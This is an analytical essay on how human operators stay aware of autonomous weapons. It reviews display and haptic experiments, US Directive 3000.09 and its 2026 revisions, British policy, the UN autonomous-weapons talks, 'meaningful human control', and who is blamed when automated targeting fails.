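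People understood the robot's behaviour and predicted its next actions better when the display showed its forecasts as well as its plans and reasons. The display explained about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores, a modest effect. Level 1 awareness didn't change, and adding information about uncertainty to the display brought no further gain.

These answers show that people knew more about the machine, but not whether they knew more about the threats around it. An operator reading the robot's reasons for taking cover isn't looking for the enemy at that moment. The two kinds of knowledge can support each other, since a robot that unexpectedly takes cover may have detected something, but a good score on one isn't evidence of a good score on the other.

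In a talk at NASA titled *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) used "transparency" to mean either an explanation of what the automation is doing and why, or a clear picture of the raw data it is working from. The second kind should improve awareness of the world directly, and he presented a test of it in air traffic control.

The test combined two experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues with 48 people who had experience of the job. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, for example by telling one to climb. All participants had an ordinary radar screen, which shows the aircraft from above, and half also had a side view that showed their altitudes. After a run of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have put an aircraft in conflict with a third one.

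Performance dropped sharply at that first failure, but much less among people with the side view. They also answered more SAGAT questions about the airspace correctly, and performed slightly better even when the aid was right. Wickens therefore raised the possibility of a "free lunch", in which a display reduces the harm from failures without reducing the benefits of automation.

However, the side view would probably help controllers even without automation, so its success doesn't show that explaining an algorithm works equally well. The result supports the recommendation, made after the Vincennes shootdown, to show altitude on the ship's large screens.

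Displays can also use touch to convey what is around a vehicle. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a self-driving car in some trials and an autonomous drone in others. In each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on the monitored vehicle from different directions. Participants had four camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate where the hazards were, or both.

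Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, which also faced hazards from above and below, than with the ground robot. If drones also take more attention in real operations, a fan-out estimate based on ground robots will be too high for a group that includes both.

Surprisingly, people rated their awareness of the vehicles' surroundings higher with the vest and the screens switched off than with four camera views. The ratings rose from 16.0 with the cameras to 21.5 with the vest for the drone, and from 21.3 to 23.7 for the car. Workload didn't rise significantly, though with 18 people the study could easily have missed a modest increase.

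They may have been right, because the task was to report where the hazards were, which the vest indicated. But the researchers measured awareness with SART, a self-rating scale, and people can't report what they failed to notice. Each person also monitored one vehicle at a time, so the study shows which type is harder to monitor but not what happens when an operator has to switch between them.

### When the automation itself is wrong

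Neither the adaptive software nor the vest has been tested under failure. Parasuraman and colleagues report no mistakes by the target identification software, and the vest in Wang's experiment indicated real hazards. Both could do harm when they fail. An operator who gets help because she is overloaded has little time to check it, so she may miss a mislabelled target. If a sensor misses a drone and the vest stays still, its wearer may assume that nothing is coming.

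The evidence is better for transparent displays. Mercado's students had to reject bad plans, and the air traffic participants had to reject a dangerous instruction. The second test was closer to what real supervisors face, because the failure came after a run of good advice.

A display helps people catch mistakes only if it shows something they can check. The 2018 review gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which no longer matters. An operator who has seen a recent intelligence report can spot the mistake, but only if the display lists the constraints. If she has no information besides the agent's, seeing the agent's reasons may make a bad plan more convincing.

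The strike on the school in Minab seems to have involved that problem, since an explanation based on the outdated record would have described a military building. Showing the record's age would have been more useful, but the RoboLeader experiment suggests that giving people the age alone may not help them, because they still have to decide what it means. A display could also show a recent image of the site, so that the officer could compare it with the record.

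## Rules that rely on an aware operator: US policy and the UN weapons talks

A clearer display adds to the time and money needed to develop a weapon, so armed forces are more likely to provide one if a rule requires it. The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, requires understandable displays and trained operators. British policy and the documents from the UN talks on autonomous weapons require less. All of them rely on human judgement, but none requires anyone to check what the operator knows when she makes a judgement.

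### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. An operator may still never use her judgment, even if the console allows it.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association complain that the Pentagon kept the term from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The United States defended the vagueness at the UN talks in 2018, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. That's reasonable, since a torpedo and a missile interceptor leave people very different amounts of time to decide. But someone has to say what a flexible standard means for each weapon, and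 outsiders can't see whether anyone has.

Several more specific clauses affect awareness.

| Subject | Requirement | Effect on awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Trained operators can readily understand it, for example because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's | Supports mode awareness |
| Feedback | The display gives transparent feedback on the system's status | Supports mode awareness |
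| Data | "Relevant personnel" can understand and audit the technology and data sources | Could expose an outdated record, but the operator may not be one of these people |
| Limits | If the system can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area, it stops or gets new input from the operator | Brings her back in when the plan no longer fits |
| Training | The armed services certify operators' training and review it periodically, so that they understand the system's limits in realistic conditions | Builds her mental model of the machine |
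| Testing | Testers use realistic conditions and examine new operating states | Shows how each mode behaves, but not whether operators know it |

Most of these clauses concern the operator's awareness of the machine. None specifically requires the display to show what the operator needs to know about the world, such as whether an aircraft is climbing. The stated purpose of the display clauses is to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and a strict reviewer could read that as requiring such information. A more lenient reviewer could approve a console that showed its own status perfectly but didn't show the aircraft's altitude.

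The directive's definition of failure is better than many researchers' because it covers faulty human-machine interaction and unanticipated situations as well as breakdowns. It would therefore include most of what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures and interaction breakdowns.

Ioana Puscas, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examined these displays and controls in *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). She treats the interface as a central part of human control because operators use it to learn what the weapon is doing and to intervene. But she doesn't think a good interface guarantees control. Control also depends on training and on how people respond to automation, so a rule that covers only the display is incomplete.

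### Who escapes the strictest review

The clause that comes closest to requiring an aware operator applies to only some weapons. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials must verify that developers have demonstrated that the displays, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgement. They could require SAGAT scores from realistic exercises as part of that demonstration, but they don't have to.

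Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption is understandable, because such attacks leave little time for approvals and the military has used these defences for decades. But in 2003, Patriot operators badly misunderstood the system they were supervising. The clauses in the table still apply to exempt weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

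Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too. They engage only targets that an operator has selected, but software may find the targets, identify them, bring them to her attention and rank them. Suppose a weapon proposes targets and fires when the operator presses a button, and she presses it every time without looking. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the decision is formally hers, whether or not she knows what she is approving. If the developers removed the button, three senior officials would have to approve the weapon twice.

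The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons at all, so software like Lavender would largely escape it.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. That made the new version due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 clauses may already be out of date.

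Trump's memorandum also requires the military's AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These are properties of the machine, and the ability to steer a weapon helps only if somebody knows that it needs steering.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, urged caution, saying that people must have confidence that AI will deliver violence only where they intend, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). But confidence is a poor test, since the Volvo drivers who crashed were more confident than those who didn't.

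The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On Sheridan's scale, this is a change from level 5 or below to level 6 if the person has time to object, or to level 7 if she only finds out afterwards. The chapter also predicts a faster tempo and says that war may require "completely autonomous systems".

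The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine is about what may come later, so this statement doesn't contradict it. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The most useful update for operators' awareness would be to the word "selected". The Pentagon could require an operator to examine some evidence for a target before it counts as her selection.

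### British policy

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this can be either real-time supervision or limits that someone sets beforehand. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "judgment", because a person who presses a button without understanding the situation is still involved. The campaign group Drone Wars UK considers the phrase too vague, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

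Those contracts make the vagueness matter more. In January 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to work for four years on software that helps soldiers find and strike targets faster. The programme, Asgard, is part of a plan to make British forces ten times as lethal within a decade. If the number of targets rises much faster than the number of people checking them, each check will have to be shorter.

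Even the requirement for human involvement may not last. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that some officials wanted to make it optional. Al Carns, as armed forces minister, said that the military must be able to do without a human in the loop "when required", although he normally insists on one. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports one official's reason, which was that Britain's adversaries wouldn't care about having a human in the loop. Another reason is jamming, which in Ukraine cuts the link between drones and their pilots. Some drones can then choose targets by themselves. No display or training can keep a pilot aware when the link is cut, so in that situation a person can exercise control only before launch.

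Britain's new government has "doubled down" on military AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether human involvement, however the ministry defined it, was preventing mistakes.

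### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. This principle does not require the person responsible for an attack to have understood it.

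A more practical report, which the group adopted in 2023, recommends that, when necessary, states limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. In 2025 negotiators were working on a draft that used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the British term "context-appropriate" with the American term "judgement" and adds "control", which many other governments and campaigners prefer.

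The treaty's review conference in November 2026 didn't settle what these words require. The 128 member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it will be binding. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

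The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

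The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The first prohibition is closely connected to situation awareness because an operator, however alert, can't reach level 3 if nobody can predict what the weapon will do. Banning unpredictable weapons would remove some of the cases in which awareness is impossible, but it wouldn't ensure that operators are aware when they use predictable ones.

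### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners use a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, divides the concept into three parts. It requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. Developers must also have designed and tested the weapon, and trained the operators, so that people can control it effectively.

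The first two parts do require an aware person. But "informed" and "enough," like "appropriate," are open to dispute. The table compares the standards.

| Standard | What it requires of people | Must the operator be aware? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Judgement that the design allows, with training and a clear display | She must be able to understand the machine, but nobody has to check what she knows during an attack |
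| US targeting doctrine of 2026, on future systems | Monitoring | Not stated |
| British policy of 2022 | Involvement suited to the context | Not necessarily |
| UN principles of 2019 | Responsibility | No |
| UN report of 2023 | Limits and training when necessary | Not directly |
| Meaningful human control, in Horowitz and Scharre's version | Informed, conscious decisions | Yes, though the standard contains no test |

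The law of war already requires something similar. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The treaty binds Britain, but the United States has never ratified it. The duty falls on whoever plans or decides on the attack, who may not be the operator. A faster tempo could also reduce how much verification counts as feasible.

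### The argument, premise by premise

The main argument against relying on these rules has three premises:

1. The rule relies on the operator's judgement to prevent wrongful attacks.
2. She can't exercise that judgement without awareness of the situation and the machine.
3. High automation and a fast tempo reduce her awareness.

The conclusion is only that an operator can formally approve attacks without controlling them. Showing that this usually happens would require a stronger third premise, that the operator's awareness regularly falls below what the judgement needs, and that premise is much harder to establish.

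Critics of the first premise reply that people can exercise control before launch. A commander who limits a drone to attacking radars in a small area for half an hour has already made the important decisions, so she doesn't need to watch it.

This holds if the limits are tight. Suppose that civilian vehicles the drone would mistake for a radar turn up at random, on average one per hour in every 50,000 square kilometres. If the drone hunts in a square 10 kilometres across for half an hour, its chance of meeting one is about one in a thousand. If it hunts in a square 100 kilometres across for a whole day, the chance is about 99%. The rule and the drone are the same in both cases, but the second commander has to forecast what will happen over a much larger area and a much longer time.

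So people still need awareness when there are limits, but they need it earlier, and they need less of it if the limits are narrow. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to operate within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, but it sets no maximum for either, so a commander who intends an all-day hunt over 10,000 square kilometres can comply.

Judgement is also shared among many people. Designers decide what the computer will treat as a missile, testers decide whether it works well enough, and commanders choose the mode. As for who must understand the system, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) requires only that an outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain, not necessarily the operator, who understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it.

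That describes how armed forces work better than the idea of a lone operator does. But each person may count on another to catch mistakes. Suppose the testers, the commander and the operator would each stop 80% of wrongful attacks. If they make their mistakes independently, fewer than 1% of those attacks get through. If all three miss the same attacks because they rely on the same wrong assumption, 20% do. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado shared the designers' error, because it trusted a label that depended on their overly broad definition of a missile.

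The second premise has only modest support, since the average correlation between awareness and performance is about 0.26. The captain of the Sides correctly judged that the Airbus was no threat, even though he wasn't sure what it was. An operator who knows she doesn't have enough information can also make a sound decision by refusing to fire.

Refusing works only if the operator realises how little she knows, and people are bad at that. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that their identification equipment was faulty. Refusing also works only if the machine waits for the operator's approval. The premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that the machine must do nothing until the operator acts, and she must have either awareness or a reliable sense of her own ignorance.

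The third premise is the weakest. The experimental evidence that automation lowers awareness is thin and mixed, and the Vincennes crew lost track of an airliner even though they were making the important decisions themselves. The part about tempo is stronger, because an operator can't assess evidence she has no time to read.

Defenders of the argument can reply that human approval is supposed to catch the rare attack that the machine gets wrong, so the operator's awareness at that moment matters, not her average awareness. She could have excellent awareness on 99 days and lack it on the hundredth, when the computer mislabels an airliner. This reply makes the premise more plausible but also harder to test. It is also a reason to measure operators' awareness during surprise failures in exercises before relying on their approval.

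Another objection is that even if this whole argument is right, it doesn't matter, because civilians may be safer without an aware operator if a machine makes fewer mistakes than she does. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants. Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, which relays an interview he gave to the Guardian, reports that he has changed his mind and now thinks a machine could apply a human-designed moral framework, with humans "on the loop" who supervise without approving each attack.

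He may be right, and people's record in this field isn't impressive. But supporting the claim requires error rates for particular targets under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to fool the machine. An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes cluster. Suppose that in 1,000 engagements people wrongly fire 20 times and software only 10. People's mistakes will probably have many causes and occur on different days, but the software's ten could all come from one faulty update and happen in an afternoon, before anyone notices the first.

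Even if the machine is better, the objection doesn't justify the rule, because safety then comes from the machine's accuracy. A rule should therefore require proof of that accuracy instead of relying on a supervisor who adds little. Omand's proposal still includes a supervisor, who would need to know enough to recognise when the moral framework was failing.

### Who takes the blame

An operator who can't prevent a mistake may still be punished for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

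One of her cases is Air France flight 447. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although misleading signals and gaps in their training had contributed to the crash.

She warns of what can happen, but it doesn't happen in every case. Sometimes no one can be blamed or punished at all. American investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent, and Central Command disciplined nobody over the F/A-18. Operators who do take the blame aren't always scapegoats, either. The supervisor of the Uber car in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. She could have seen the pedestrian by watching the road, but Uber had also supervised her poorly.

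Investigators can use Billings's perfect observer to separate these cases. If an ideal operator with the same display, training and time would also have approved the attack, the fault lies with whoever provided those conditions. If most well-trained operators would have stopped it, the actual operator deserves some of the blame. Investigators need to know what was on her screen and how long she had to apply this test, so a rule that relies on her judgement should also require the military to record both.

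The directive's training clause could help or hurt the operator after a wrongful attack. Officials could cite her certificate as proof that she understood the weapon and should have known better. Her lawyer could use it to find out who certified her and whether anyone had tested her with a machine that made mistakes.
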